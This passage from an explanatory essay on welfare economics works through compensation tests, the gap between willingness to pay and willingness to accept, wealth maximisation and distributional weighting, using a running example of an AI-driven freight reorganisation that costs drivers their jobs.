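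This removes the reversals and inconsistent rankings, but few changes pass, and an economist would need to know what everyone would choose under distributions that have never existed. Samuelson mainly wanted to know whether a rise in national income shows that a society is better off, and he concluded that it does not. In the village, whichever harvest is grown, the other is worth more at the prices that then prevail.

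The freight reorganisation might pass even Samuelson's test. It moves the same goods with less work, so the region can have at least as much of everything as before, with labour to spare. This assumes that the drivers do not enjoy driving. If they do, the region loses something that no redistribution of goods can replace in kind, and whether the reorganisation passes depends on how much they enjoy it and who would have to compensate them.

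### Adding up the sums of money

Most economists who apply the Kaldor–Hicks test add up compensating variations instead of comparing sets of possible distributions. In 1974 Robin Boadway showed that this sum can be positive even when the winners could not compensate the losers.

Suppose Ada and Ben, with the same tastes as before, always have 10 loaves and 10 jugs of wine between them, and wine always costs $1 a jug. In the state where Ada is rich, she has all the loaves and four jugs, Ben has six jugs, and bread costs $2 a loaf. In the state where Ben is rich, he has four loaves and all the jugs, Ada has six loaves, and bread costs 50 cents a loaf. Neither state is wasteful, and the total quantities are the same, so neither is an improvement on the other by Kaldor's test.

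When the state changes from Ada being rich to Ben being rich, Ada's score falls from 24 to 12. At 50 cents a loaf, she could get back to 24 points with 12 loaves, which cost $6. Her goods are worth $3, so her CV is −$3. Ben's score rises from 12 to 24. He needs only $6 to score 12, and his goods are worth $12, so his CV is +$6. The two CVs sum to +$3.

When they move back, bread costs $2 again. Ada needs $12 to keep her 12 points and has $24, so her CV is +$12. Ben needs $12 to keep his 24 points and has $6, so his CV is −$6. The sum is +$6. Each move appears to create a surplus, although the same bread and wine only change hands.

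The surplus is not real because the payment would change the prices. To compensate Ada after the first move, Ben would have to give her enough money to buy 12 loaves, but there are only 10. As she bid for more bread, the price would rise. The only way to return her to 24 points without waste is to give her all the loaves and four jugs, which puts Ben back where he started.

This result extends beyond the example. If the total quantities of goods stay the same, their total value at the new prices is the same before and after the move. Each person could return to their old level of satisfaction by buying back their old goods, and could usually do so for less by buying more of what has become cheaper. The money left over after everyone has done this is the sum of the CVs, so the sum is never negative, and it is positive whenever relative prices have changed and someone would change what they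 buy in response. Feldman concludes that, for moves between efficient states, the inconsistency is "the rule, not the exception".

Blackorby and Donaldson (1990) made this one of four objections in a review article arguing against the use of these sums in cost–benefit analysis. They also objected to the ethical judgements implicit in adding up dollars regardless of who receives them. But they showed that the sum still has a limited use. Suppose the government can make lump-sum transfers, payments that do not depend on anything the recipient does and so do not distort choices. Then the sum of CVs is positive for every change in which the winners could compensate the losers, but it is also positive for some changes in which they could not. A negative sum is therefore good evidence against a change, while a positive one is only a reason to look further. If the drivers needed $35,000 a year each,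 the reorganisation's sum of −$10m would show that the households could not compensate them.

### A change that makes everyone worse off

Lozada's 2021 draft shows that a change can pass Kaldor's test even if it makes everyone worse off. The draft defines the test as the economist Takashi Hayashi does: a change passes if some division of the new total quantities of goods would leave everyone at least as well off as before and somebody better off. Only the possibility of such a division matters, so a change that increases the total quantities of goods can pass however the goods are actually divided.

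Suppose Ada has 10 loaves and Ben has 10 jugs, which gives each of them 20 points. A reform raises output to 11 loaves and 11 jugs, but gives the jugs to Ada and the loaves to Ben, so each now has 11 points. The reform still passes the Kaldor–Hicks test, because each would have 22 points if they swapped.

This problem arises only where people cannot trade, as with rationed goods, public services or licences that the holder may not sell, because otherwise Ada and Ben would swap at once. Kaldor also wrote of compensation paid by the people who gain, but here both people lose, so the usual sum of CVs would be negative. Lozada thinks that Hayashi's definition is closer to the test's original purpose, but he labelled the draft "very rough" and questioned in a note in his general proof whether it needs a further assumption. The bread and wine example does not depend on that proof, and it shows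 that a test of what people could do after a change can approve a change that nobody wants if they do not go on to do it.

### When the contradictions disappear

Feldman lists conditions under which economists can add gains and losses without contradicting themselves. One is that there is only one good. Many law and economics scholars in effect assume this when they recommend whichever legal rule maximises total wealth. Another is that relative prices do not change, the standard assumption in cost–benefit studies. A third is that people do not switch from more expensive goods to cheaper ones. In that case, restoring their old level of satisfaction costs exactly what their old goods cost, and Boadway's false surplus disappears.

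Even if prices change and people switch, the contradictions disappear when people have identical tastes and spend their money in the same proportions however rich they are (homothetic tastes). Moving money from Ben to Ada then doesn't change total demand, so prices stay the same and the compensation can be paid at the prices used to calculate it.

Blackorby and Donaldson found that this requirement can be relaxed only a little. To rule out reversals and inconsistent rankings, all households must have almost identical "quasi-homothetic" preferences. Roughly, this means rich and poor households may divide their budgets differently, but everyone must divide an extra dollar in the same way. A billionaire, for example, would have to spend as much of an extra dollar on groceries as a cleaner would. They concluded that real economies do not meet this condition, and surveys of household spending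 would support that conclusion.

Defenders of the test reply that the contradictions rarely matter when the changes are small, and the arithmetic supports them. Suppose Ada and Ben share 100 loaves of bread and 100 jugs of wine. Ada always spends three quarters of her income on bread and Ben one quarter of his, and both spend the rest on wine. When each has $100, bread and wine both cost $1. If wealth shifts towards Ada until bread costs $1.40, adding up the CVs shows a false surplus of $2.52. If it shifts only until bread costs $1.04, the false surplus is 3 cents. Making the price change ten times smaller makes the error about 85 times smaller.

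The gap between the two measures of a gain also shrinks. Suppose that each household in the freight example spends a tenth of its $60,000 on certain goods, both before and after their price falls by 1%. Its gain is $60.27 a year measured by CV and $60.33 measured by EV. For a million households the difference is about $60,000, which is trivial compared with a net gain of $30m. Feldman cites work by Robert Willig (1976) showing that both measures are usually close to the area under an ordinary demand curve, which economists can estimate from sales.

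These defences work well for a bridge or a change in the price of one product, but they are less convincing for changes that alter many prices at once, or one important price by a lot. A driver's wage is also a price, and in the freight example each driver's income falls by a third. If AI systems reorganised transport, retail and office work across a country at the same time, relative wages could change a great deal, and so could the pattern of demand as income moved between groups. Economists would then be adding up gains and losses at prices that might not hold if anyone actually paid the compensation.

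According to the HET Website, Kaldor and later Scitovsky also defended a more modest version of the test, which shows only what is economically possible and leaves politicians to decide which changes to make and whether the winners should compensate the losers. Glick and Lozada, who criticise the economic case for free trade, go further. They want economists only to identify the effects on different groups and to leave any overall verdict to public debate. In the freight example, an economist who took their advice would report the households' gain and the drivers' loss without subtracting one from the other. Politicians would then have to weigh the two themselves, and many would probably begin by comparing the total gain with the total loss.

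## Putting a price on a loss: paying to avoid it or being paid to accept it

To compare gains and losses in money, an economist needs one sum for each person's loss, but there are two ways to measure it. For a driver who might lose his job, it could be the most he would pay to keep the job, which is his willingness to pay (WTP), or the least he would accept to give it up, which is his willingness to accept (WTA). A loser's WTA is the compensating variation used in Kaldor's test, and his WTP is the equivalent variation used in Hicks's test.

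If the drivers in the freight example lose only pay, each would pay up to $15,000 a year to avoid the loss and would need $15,000 a year to accept it. The two amounts can differ if the drivers also value the work itself. Suppose that, beyond the $15,000 in pay, each driver would pay $10,000 a year to keep the work but would need $25,000 a year to make up for losing it.

| | Lost pay per driver | Lost work per driver | Total for 2,000 drivers | Households' gain | Net |
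|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By WTP | $15,000 | $10,000 | $50m | $60m | +$10m |
| By WTA | $15,000 | $25,000 | $80m | $60m | −$20m |

The reorganisation passes if the work is worth less than $15,000 a year to the average driver and fails if it is worth more. Drivers answering honestly would, on average, pay less than that to keep the work but want more than that to give it up.

### Why one loss has two prices

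What a person owns limits how much they can pay to avoid a loss (their willingness to pay, or WTP), but nothing limits how much they can demand to accept it (their willingness to accept, or WTA). Someone on $45,000 a year cannot pay $1m to keep his sight, though he might well refuse $1m to give it up.

Suppose that a person's satisfaction is their income m multiplied by their health, which is 1 when they are well. An illness would take away a share s of their health. The most they would pay to avoid it and the least they would take to put up with it are then:

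(m − WTP) × 1 = m × (1 − s), so WTP = sm

(m + WTA) × (1 − s) = m × 1, so WTA = sm/(1 − s)

For someone on $45,000 a year, the two prices are close when the loss is small and far apart when it is large.

| Share of health lost | WTP to avoid it | WTA to bear it |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $450 | $455 |
| 10% | $4,500 | $5,000 |
| 50% | $22,500 | $45,000 |
| 90% | $40,500 | $405,000 |
| 100% | $45,000 | No sum is enough |

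The top row illustrates Willig's 1976 result that the choice of measure hardly matters when the stakes are small. The bottom rows illustrate the economist Michael Hanemann's 1991 point that the gap depends on how easily other things can replace what a person loses, and on how much more of it people want as they get richer. Someone who can buy an identical mug nearby for $6 will not ask much more than that for his own, or pay much more for another. The gap can be much larger for the loss of a person's eyes, because nothing on sale can replace them.

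The drivers' two prices could arise in the same way. A driver who would pay $25,000 a year to keep a $45,000 job thinks driving for $20,000 is as good as other work for $30,000, so he would take a third less pay to drive. If he would make the same trade at any income, driving for $45,000 is as good to him as other work for $67,500. Other work actually pays him $30,000, so he would need another $37,500 a year, $15,000 for the lost pay and $22,500 for no longer driving. At that price the drivers' losses come to $75m, and the reorganisation fails. So the choice of measure can determine whether the reorganisation passes, even if everyone reasons as economics textbooks assume.

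### Mugs, tokens and chocolate

Experiments have also found large gaps where this theory predicts almost none. If a student on $20,000 a year would pay $5 for a mug, the formula above implies that she would sell it for about an eighth of a cent more.

In *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem*, Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1990) first had 44 Cornell students trade tokens. They told each student how much cash that student could redeem a token for, gave tokens to half the class, and had everyone mark on a form the prices at which they would buy or sell. Over three rounds, the students made 33 trades, the number theory predicted. The experimenters then gave every second student a coffee mug that cost $6 in the university bookstore and ran four more rounds under almost the same rules. One of the four rounds, picked at random, would count for real money.

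The mugs were handed out at random, so if owning a mug does not change how much a person values it, about half of the 22 mugs should have changed hands in each round. The students made four trades in the first round, one in the second, and two in each of the others. The median owner wanted $5.25, while the median buyer offered $2.25 to $2.75. Confusion about the rules or the trouble of trading should also have reduced trade in tokens.

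Another experiment compared sellers and buyers of mugs with a third group, called choosers, who had no mug and decided at each price whether they would rather receive a mug or the money. Sellers faced the same options, since they too would go home with either a mug or the cash. The median seller valued the mug at $7.12, the median chooser at $3.12 and the median buyer at $2.87. Differences in wealth cannot explain why sellers valued the mug more than choosers did, and most of the gap between sellers and buyers came from owners' reluctance to sell.

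Jack Knetsch had found the same effect without using money. He gave one class mugs and offered to swap them for chocolate bars, and 89% kept their mugs. He gave another class chocolate bars and offered to swap them for mugs, and only 10% swapped. A third class started with neither and picked one, and 56% chose the mug.

Richard Thaler had named this the endowment effect. He and his colleagues explained it by loss aversion, the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain. If a loss counts λ times as much as a gain, an owner who sees selling as a loss will want about λ times what the mug is worth to a chooser. Healthcare Economist's *Kahneman and Tversky’s Prospect Theory posit that individuals have loss aversion* (2024) reports a meta-analysis that puts λ at 1.955 on average, with a 95% probability that the true figure is between 1.82 and 2.10. Sellers wanted 2.3 times as much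 as choosers in this experiment, and exactly twice as much in a repeat with the price tags left on the mugs, so the explanation fits well.

### How large the gap is

*A Review of WTA/WTP Studies* (Horowitz and McConnell, 1999) covers 45 studies with 208 experiments, on goods ranging from chocolates to nuclear waste sites. The mean ratio of WTA to WTP was 7.17, but a few very large ratios raise the mean, and the median was 2.60. The mean excludes a ratio of 2,858 from a study of food contaminated with salmonella.

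| Type of good | Average WTA divided by average WTP |
|---|---|
| Public or non-market goods | 10.41 |
| Health and safety | 10.06 |
| Ordinary private goods | 2.92 |
| Lotteries | 2.10 |
| Receiving something sooner or later | 1.95 |

The order is roughly what Hanemann's theory predicts, because clean air and safety have few substitutes, but the theory cannot explain a ratio of nearly three for mugs and pens. Careless experimental design does not seem to explain it either. Experiments with real money did not produce significantly lower ratios than hypothetical questions, and methods that gave people an incentive to answer truthfully produced higher ones. Students, the usual subjects, had lower ratios than the general public. The drivers' ratio for the work itself, 2.5, is slightly below the median, so the two verdicts in the freight example do not depend on an unusually large gap.

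Experience may narrow the gap. In John List's experiments at sports-card shows, seasoned traders readily swapped the items he gave them, while beginners tended to keep theirs. Horowitz and McConnell thought the evidence on practice within experiments was weak, and pointed out that the gap matters most in public policy decisions, where people rarely have any practice.

### Does the gap survive training?

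In *The willingness to pay-willingness to accept gap, the "endowment effect," subject misconceptions* (2005), Plott and Zeiler argued that people in these experiments might misunderstand how they were being asked to state a value. They combined precautions that other researchers had used separately. They kept answers anonymous, used a procedure under which an honest answer is the best one, and trained people before asking for their values. With these precautions, owners and buyers valued mugs equally.

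But people had practised with lottery tickets before they valued the mugs, and in those rounds sellers still wanted more than buyers would pay. Isoni, Loomes and Sugden (2011) ran new experiments and confirmed that there was no gap for mugs but a persistent one for lotteries. Plott and Zeiler (2010), in *Endowment Effect Theory, Subject Misconceptions and Enhancement Effect Theory*, replied that the lottery rounds were only training and that many of the answers made no sense under any theory. They admitted that their abstract could be misleading if read on its own, but stood by the result for mugs. Fehr, Hakimov and Kübler (2015), in *The willingness to pay–willingness to accept gap*, then reported that they had failed to replicate the original finding.

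The gap between what people will pay for a mug and what they will accept to give one up therefore seems to depend on experimental procedure in ways that nobody fully understands. That weakens the case for loss aversion as a fixed feature of people's preferences. It does little to weaken the case for a gap when the loss is a job or a person's health, because ordinary theory predicts one there anyway.

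If loss aversion causes the endowment effect, the most loss-averse people should show the widest gaps between their selling and buying prices. *Willingness to Accept, Willingness to Pay, and Loss Aversion* (Chapman, Dean and colleagues, 2023) tested this in four surveys of 4,000 American adults in total, with real payments. Each person stated both a buying and a selling price for lottery tickets, such as one with an even chance of paying about $10 or nothing. On average, people would sell a ticket for 90% of its expected value and buy it for 68%, or about $4.50 and $3.40 for the example ticket. The surveys also measured loss aversion in three ways, for instance by finding how much people would risk losing for an even chance of a fixed gain. More loss-averse people did not show a larger gap between the two prices.

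Two other studies, one of students and one in Germany that used a physical object, did find a link. Chapman and colleagues found hints of a link among the 5–10% of people with the highest scores on a short intelligence test, which might explain why the student study differed from theirs.

They also found that a person's WTA and WTP were either unrelated or weakly negatively related. An earlier version, *Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept are Probably Less Correlated*, put the correlation in published experiments with students at 0.15 to 0.2. About 30% of people stated a higher buying price than selling price, though rounding in the price lists may account for up to half of these cases. Multiplying what the drivers would pay to keep their work by an average ratio of WTA to WTP might therefore give roughly the right total, but it would not show how much to pay any particular driver.

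Chapman and colleagues think that caution might explain the results better. A person unsure whether a mug is worth $3 or $6 to him may refuse to sell it for less than $6 and refuse to pay more than $3. On this account, the two prices are the ends of a range, and the real loss may be anywhere in between. If the drivers are cautious in this way, their loss of the work could be worth anywhere from $12,000 to $20,000 a year, and the reorganisation could pass or fail accordingly. Asking former drivers might narrow the range, since they know what they miss.

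### Who has to buy from whom

The usual argument for choosing between WTA and WTP depends on who has a right to what. If the drivers are entitled to their work, the region has to buy it from them at their WTA. If they are not, they have to pay the region to leave things as they are, and can offer at most their WTP. Similarly, people don't limit a theft victim's loss to what he would have paid the thief to go away, because he had a right to what was stolen.

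According to the Coase theorem, named after the economist Ronald Coase, people who can bargain at no cost will put a resource to the same use whoever owns it at the start, as long as changes in their wealth do not affect what they want. Kahneman and colleagues tested this with 35 pairs of students. In each pair, one student won a chocolate bar in a simple game, and the other got a ticket worth $3 to its owner and $5 to the winner of the chocolate. Twenty-nine pairs agreed on a price for the ticket. Chance decided who won the chocolate, so about half of the bars should also have been sold, but only seven were.

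In the freight example, whether the reorganisation goes ahead depends on who holds the right to decide at the start, even if bargaining costs nothing. If the drivers can refuse, they will want $80m a year for their consent, and the households have only $60m to offer, so it does not happen. If the region can reorganise without the drivers' consent, they can offer $50m to prevent it, but the households will turn them down and it goes ahead.

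Horowitz and McConnell describe a similar effect on land. Taking their average ratio of about seven at face value, they suggest that roughly seven times as much land would escape development if the public held the right to develop it and landowners had to buy that right. This estimate is very rough, and the median ratio suggests something nearer to 2.6 times, but either figure would visibly change a country's landscape. They also repeat Knetsch's complaint that analysts use WTP to value environmental damage even where the environment can only get worse and WTA is the proper measure.

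As with a baseline of entitlements, this argument only helps if people agree on who has a right to what. A driver whose employer can dismiss him at a month's notice has no legal right to his job, though he may feel that twenty years on the road have earned him something. Kaldor wanted to keep such judgements out of economics. An analyst who uses WTP because the drivers have no contracts is relying on the law to settle who has a right to what, while one who uses WTA is judging that the drivers have a claim the law doesn't recognise.

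Giving the right to whoever benefits from the present arrangement, so that every loser can demand their WTA, would favour whatever arrangement already exists, as the Pareto criterion does. The drivers would demand $80m to accept the reorganisation, which would block it. If it had already happened, the households would demand $60m to go back and the drivers would pay at most $50m, so the new system would stay. If the same group held the right under both arrangements, the starting point would not matter. The region would end up with the old system if the drivers held the right and the new system if the households did.

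### Whether dislike of losing should count

For a mug, standard theory predicts almost no gap between what people would pay to get it and what they would accept to give it up, so any real gap must have another cause, perhaps loss aversion or caution. If loss aversion is the cause, it matters whether it is a mistake, which an analyst should correct for, or part of the harm.

One argument for calling the owners' higher price a mistake is that they had held their mugs for only a few minutes in these experiments, too short a time to grow fond of them. Choosers with the same options valued the mugs less than half as highly. If training removes the difference, as Plott and Zeiler found, people who understood the situation better would not want the extra money. Many people also expect a loss to hurt for longer than it does. A driver who demands $25,000 a year before the change might find after two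 years that $15,000 would have been plenty.

Kahneman and colleagues disagreed, and concluded that preferences do depend on what a person already has. If losing something hurts more than never having had it, the pain is real, whatever its cause. A person whose dog dies still grieves, even if a different dog would have made him just as happy.

The two positions are closer on the drivers than on the mugs. Kahneman and colleagues distinguished the instant effect they had found from attachment that grows over years and from the skill people gain in using what they own. A driver may know every road in the region and have friends at each depot. Losing these would hurt him even if he had no loss aversion, because he cannot buy them elsewhere. An analyst who distrusts the mug experiments can therefore accept most of a driver's WTA and leave out whatever part would vanish with a little practice or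 time. Separating the two parts in a real survey would be difficult, and no experiment with mugs or lottery tickets has shown how to do it.

In informal pilot experiments, Kahneman and colleagues had the impression that the endowment effect was stronger when people held the object than when they had only a right to receive it later. If so, a household with a legal right to cheaper freight next year may feel little pain at losing it, while a driver with no contract may feel a great deal at losing the job he already has. Counting loss aversion as harm would then favour the driver, whereas going by legal rights would favour the household.

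### Claims without a ceiling

The lack of any limit on WTA is also a practical problem. Measured by WTP, with honest answers, the reorganisation has a surplus of $10m a year. If an analyst adds up what people claim, one driver who claims to need $11m a year to make up for his lost work would turn that into a deficit. Under WTP, a driver can claim at most his whole income of $45,000. But if all 2,000 drivers did so, the total would be $90m, so the cap reduces the effect of lying but doesn't eliminate it.

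Some people refuse to name any price, and they may be sincere. Horowitz and McConnell left out a survey on safety in which 81% of the people asked for their willingness to accept (WTA) would not accept the trade on any terms. If an analyst took such answers literally, a single refusal would outweigh any finite gain, and the Kaldor–Hicks test would become as strict as the Pareto criterion. Some researchers have dropped these answers, but doing so ignores the people who say they would lose most.

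The value people state can depend on how they are asked, even when they answer honestly. In *BDM mechanism design choice impact on valuation elicitation*, Palma, Drichoutis and Horlick (2026) used a procedure in which a randomly drawn offer decides whether a person sells, so nobody can gain by misstating a value. The experimenters fixed what the item was worth to each person, yet the average WTA rose when they raised the highest possible offer.

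The economist Jerry Hausman, whose criticisms the OECD has summarised, distrusts surveys that ask people to value things nobody sells, partly because of the gap between willingness to pay and willingness to accept. He concluded that people "invent their answers on the fly". When the state takes someone's land, courts usually avoid the problem by awarding the market price, but the pleasure a driver takes in his work has no market price.

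An AI system that planned the region's freight could avoid surveys by estimating people's losses from what they buy and which jobs they take. But most of that data would reflect what people are willing to pay, which is a poor guide to what the same people would accept as compensation. The system could predict the drivers' purchases very accurately and still give a poor estimate of how much money would make up for the loss of their work. To find out, it would have to ask them, and they would have a strong incentive to name a high figure.

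## Counting dollars or counting welfare when compensation is not paid

Suppose an analyst has solved these problems and knows that each driver loses exactly $15,000 a year. The reorganisation passes the Kaldor–Hicks test by $30m a year, but the households keep their whole gain and each driver has to live on $30,000. The main moral objection to the test is that drivers don't benefit from compensation that the households could have paid but didn't.

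Sen developed this objection in a 2000 article on cost–benefit analysis, concluding that compensation tests are "either redundant or unconvincing". If the winners pay full compensation, the result is a Pareto improvement, and nobody needs another test to approve it. If they don't pay, it is hard to see why the mere possibility of payment makes the change good. He imagined someone reassuring "my dear loser" that full compensation was possible, while having no intention of paying it.

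The British economist I. M. D. Little had criticised the test on different grounds half a century earlier. As de Jasay reports, Little pointed out that Kaldor and Hicks had offered a definition of a good change and called it a test. A thermometer can test for fever because doctors can define fever without mentioning thermometers, but Kaldor and Hicks had no separate account of a good change. In *A Critique of Welfare Economics*, Little (1950) tried to separate the claims that economists can verify from their value judgements. His own criterion used both kinds of claim. He would approve a change if the losers could not profitably bribe the winners to oppose it and if it did not make the distribution of wealth worse. The drivers can't outbid the households, so the reorganisation meets the first condition. But it takes from people on $45,000 and gives to people on $60,000, so anyone who dislikes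 inequality will probably say that it fails the second.

The calculation is still useful despite the dilemma. A government that finds a surplus of $30m knows that it could combine the reorganisation with payments that leave nobody worse off, and can start looking for a way to make them. That justifies calculating the surplus, but not going ahead without the payments. Some defenders of the test reply that people who lose from one decision will gain from others, but this holds only if the same people do not keep losing.

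### Is wealth a value?

Some lawyers have argued that a change can be good because it makes society wealthier, even if the losers are not compensated. The best known is Richard Posner, an American judge and legal scholar. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Economic Analysis of Law*, he claimed in 1973 that the rules of the common law are efficient and that legal rules ought to be efficient. He called rules efficient if they maximise society's total willingness to pay.

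Posner gave an example of what this implies. A scarce hormone could save a poor family's child from dwarfism, or make a rich family's child, who would reach normal height anyway, a few inches taller. If the rich family will pay $20,000 and the poor family can raise only $5,000, the hormone is worth more to the rich family by Posner's measure. He accepted that it would bring more happiness to the poor family.

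In *Is Wealth a Value?*, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin (1980) denied that extra wealth is good in itself. He imagined a poor, sick man who would sell a favourite book for $2 because he needs medicine, and a rich man who would pay $3 for it on the off chance that he reads it. If a tyrant takes the book and gives it to the rich man, society is $1 wealthier. Dworkin argued that this is not an improvement in any respect, so there isn't even a small gain for the injustice to outweigh. Wealth may be a means to other things worth having, but then its defenders have to show that more wealth brings those things.

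In *The Value of Wealth*, Posner (1980) replied to two critics, Dworkin and Anthony Kronman. One of his main arguments in those years was that people usually grow rich in a market by supplying what others want, so a society that seeks wealth rewards hard work and honest dealing. He thought wealth maximisation was better than utilitarianism, which has to count a sadist's pleasure. But wealth maximisation also counts that pleasure if the sadist can pay. The drivers, too, spent their careers supplying what others wanted. By 1990 Posner had stopped defending the principle as a complete ethical theory, but he still recommended it to common-law judges, who he thought could do little about the distribution of wealth.

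### Weighting dollars by income

Economists who accept Dworkin's conclusion can keep the calculation but multiply each dollar by a distributional weight, which is larger for poorer people. In *Updating Circular A-4*, McKenney gives essentially Pigou's reason, that an extra dollar matters more to a poor person than to a rich one.

A report from the Washington Center for Equitable Growth, *Distributional weighting in benefit cost analysis is practical and effective* (2025), explains that analysts usually derive the weights from a simple model of how satisfaction depends on income, called the iso-elastic utility function. If c is a person's income, their satisfaction is:

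u(c) = c^(1 − η) / (1 − η), or ln c when η = 1

An extra dollar then adds c^(−η) to satisfaction, so the parameter η (the Greek letter eta) sets how fast a dollar loses value as income rises. Doubling someone's income divides the value of their next dollar by 2^η, so it halves if η is 1 and falls to a quarter if η is 2. If η is 0, a dollar is worth the same to everyone, as in the unweighted Kaldor–Hicks test.

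| Income | η = 0 | η = 1 | η = 1.4 | η = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $30,000 | 1 | 2 | 2.64 | 4 |
| $45,000 | 1 | 1.33 | 1.50 | 1.78 |
| $60,000 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $120,000 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.25 |

The table shows what an extra dollar is worth at each income, relative to its worth at $60,000. An AI planner that adds up dollar gains and losses is using the first column, even if its designers didn't intend that.

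### The freight example with weights

Without weights, the reorganisation passes, with gains of $60m and losses of $30m.

With η = 1, each household's satisfaction rises by ln 60,060 − ln 60,000 = ln 1.001, or 0.0009995, so a million households gain 999.5. Each driver's satisfaction falls by ln 45,000 − ln 30,000 = ln 1.5, or 0.4055, so 2,000 drivers lose 810.9. The reorganisation still passes, but narrowly.

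With η = 2, satisfaction is −1/c. Each household gains 1/60,000 − 1/60,060, or about 0.00000001665, so a million households together gain 0.0167. Each driver loses 1/30,000 − 1/45,000, or about 0.0000111, so 2,000 drivers together lose 0.0222. The total loss exceeds the total gain, so the reorganisation now fails.

The units of satisfaction change with η, so only the ratio of losses to gains is comparable between one row and the next:

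| η | Losses as a share of gains | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | Passes |
| 1 | 81% | Passes |
| 1.4 | 99% | Passes, barely |
| 2 | 133% | Fails |

The verdict changes at an η of about 1.42. The US government's 2023 guidance used 1.4 and the British Treasury's 2022 guidance used 1.3, so a small disagreement about η could reverse the verdict.

Applying one weight to a person's whole loss, a common shortcut, can also change the verdict. The US guidance gave each income group a single weight, based on its median income. If η is 2 and the analyst weights a driver's whole loss at his starting income of $45,000, each lost dollar counts 1.78 times. The total loss is then $53m in household dollars, and the reorganisation passes. But each dollar matters more as the driver gets poorer, and his last lost dollar counts four times. The full calculation therefore puts the loss at $80m, and the reorganisation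 fails. The shortcut works well for small changes but understates large losses, which matter most here.

### Where η comes from

Economists estimate η from how people save, how they take risks and how satisfied they say they are at different incomes. Roughly speaking, someone whose η is 1 would accept an even chance of doubling their income or losing up to half of it, while someone whose η is 2 would risk losing at most a third.

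But a driver's attitude to his own risks does not show how much a dollar is worth to him compared with what it is worth to someone else. The formula makes that comparison by assuming that everyone with the same income gets the same satisfaction from it. Robbins was willing to make that assumption, but thought its basis was ethical. John Harsanyi offered one such basis in the 1950s, proposing that we judge a society as if we had an equal chance of being anyone in it. In the freight example, people about to be randomly assigned to the 1,002,000 places would accept the reorganisation if their η were 1 and refuse it if their η were 2.

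Sen suggested that when people disagree about weights, an analyst can take the whole range that seems reasonable and report only the verdicts that hold throughout it. If η could be anything from 1 to 2, the reorganisation gets no verdict, but it would pass at every value in that range if it cut the drivers' pay only to $40,000. Sen also proposed treating weights as provisional, since people may not understand what a weight implies until they see which projects pass under it. He thought insisting on a complete ranking often led analysts to ignore important losses they could not measure exactly.

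### The argument for counting every dollar alike

The American economist Arnold Harberger argued in 1971 that analysts should normally add up gains and losses without regard to who receives them. He later warned that weighting gains and losses by income could justify very wasteful projects. With η = 2, for example, a dollar counts four times as much to someone with an income of $60,000 as to someone with an income of $120,000. A scheme that took $100 from the richer person and gave $26 to the poorer one would therefore pass the weighted test, even if the other $74 were wasted.

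As Robinson recounts in *Guidance Is Not Enough*, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) added weights to Circular A-4, its main guidance on analysing regulations, in November 2023, and the Trump administration rescinded the new version in January 2025. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth report argues that economists pay too much attention to efficiency and too little to welfare, and that many agencies could use weights. While the new version was in place, one of the report's authors worked on the first weighted analysis to appear in the Federal Register, the government's official journal.

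*Why Office of Management and Budget's (OMB) Social Welfare Function Is Not Society's Social Welfare Function* objects that the weights heavily penalise people with high incomes and could cause substantial inefficiency when agencies apply them to property losses. At an η of 1.4, each dollar of a household with half the median income counts 2.64 times. An agency could therefore justify making middle-income taxpayers spend $260 to prevent $100 of damage to the household's property, even though giving the household $100 would be much cheaper.

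The paper also warns that the weights could make richer people's lives count for less when agencies value protection against fatal accidents. Agencies value this protection by what people will pay for it, and richer people will pay more. The guidance assumed that the weights exactly cancel this difference. But if someone on twice the median income would pay twice as much for safety, and each of their dollars counts 0.38 times, a risk to their life counts only about three-quarters as much as the same risk to someone on the median income, which few supporters of the weights would want.

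Kip Viscusi, an economist who criticised the guidance, thinks that even a centrist Democratic administration would probably have revoked it because of the weights. In *Advice on Guidance*, Blomquist recommends a compromise in which the main estimates use market values and analysts show the effects on different groups separately. Glick and Lozada go further and propose that economists give no overall verdict, whereas under Blomquist's compromise officials would still see the $30m surplus beside each driver's $15,000 loss.

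### Leaving distribution to the income tax

Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell, Harvard scholars of law and economics, argued in 1994 that the income tax redistributes more efficiently than legal rules do. Suppose courts make rich defendants pay more than the harm they cause, and this costs rich people 1% of whatever they earn. This reduces their incentive to work by the same amount as an extra 1% tax on their income would, and it also gives them a reason to waste money avoiding lawsuits. If courts went back to ordinary damages and the government taxed the rich an extra 1% of their income, they would have the same incentive to work but would stop wasting that money. With more left to share, everyone could be better off.

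In the freight example, this argument implies that the region should not protect the drivers by keeping the old system, which costs the households $60m a year to save the drivers $30m. A levy that pays the drivers $30m is better for the households unless collecting it wastes another $30m or more.

One reply is that governments seldom adjust the tax. The *Welfare Economics* post on Interfluidity gives several reasons why losers may get nothing, including political inertia and winners who have bought the politicians. It adds that Hotelling, unlike Kaldor and Hicks, admitted that imperfect politics might be a reason to change his recommendations. If the tax won't change, the choice is between the old system and an uncompensated reorganisation, and a tax the government could have levied helps a driver no more than a payment the households could have made. The post also says there is a respectable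 case for paying less than full compensation, because people should keep some incentive to learn new skills.

Another reply is that an income tax cannot single out the drivers. Suppose the region also has 200,000 clerks who have always earned $30,000 and whom the reorganisation does not affect. A tax office that looks only at income cannot tell a former driver from a clerk. A tax credit that restored the drivers' $15,000 would have to go to all 202,000 people and would cost about $3bn a year. If the government instead split $30m among all of them, each driver would get about $149.

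Kaplow and Shavell's supporters can answer that the tax should treat the drivers like anyone else with the same income. If the goal is to put money where it does the most good, a driver on $30,000 does not need another dollar more than a clerk on $30,000 does, because the utility function depends only on present income. The complaint that the tax misses the drivers therefore rests on a different idea, that people have a claim because they have lost something. Distributional weights do not account for such claims either. A separate fund for drivers could honour them, but someone would have to set it up and prove who qualifies.

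### Priority to the worst off

John Rawls argued that inequalities are just only if they benefit the least advantaged. He meant this for a society's basic institutions, not for individual reforms, but economists have turned it into a rule for ranking outcomes, called leximin. It compares the worst-off people in each outcome and, if they are equally well off, the next worst off. In the freight example, the worst off have $45,000 under the old system and $30,000 under the new one. The reorganisation therefore ranks below the old system, and would do so even if every household that benefits gained a million dollars.

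Leximin is as strict as the Pareto criterion about losses to the worst off, but it does not favour the status quo. If the region had already reorganised, a return to the old system would pass leximin but fail the Pareto criterion.

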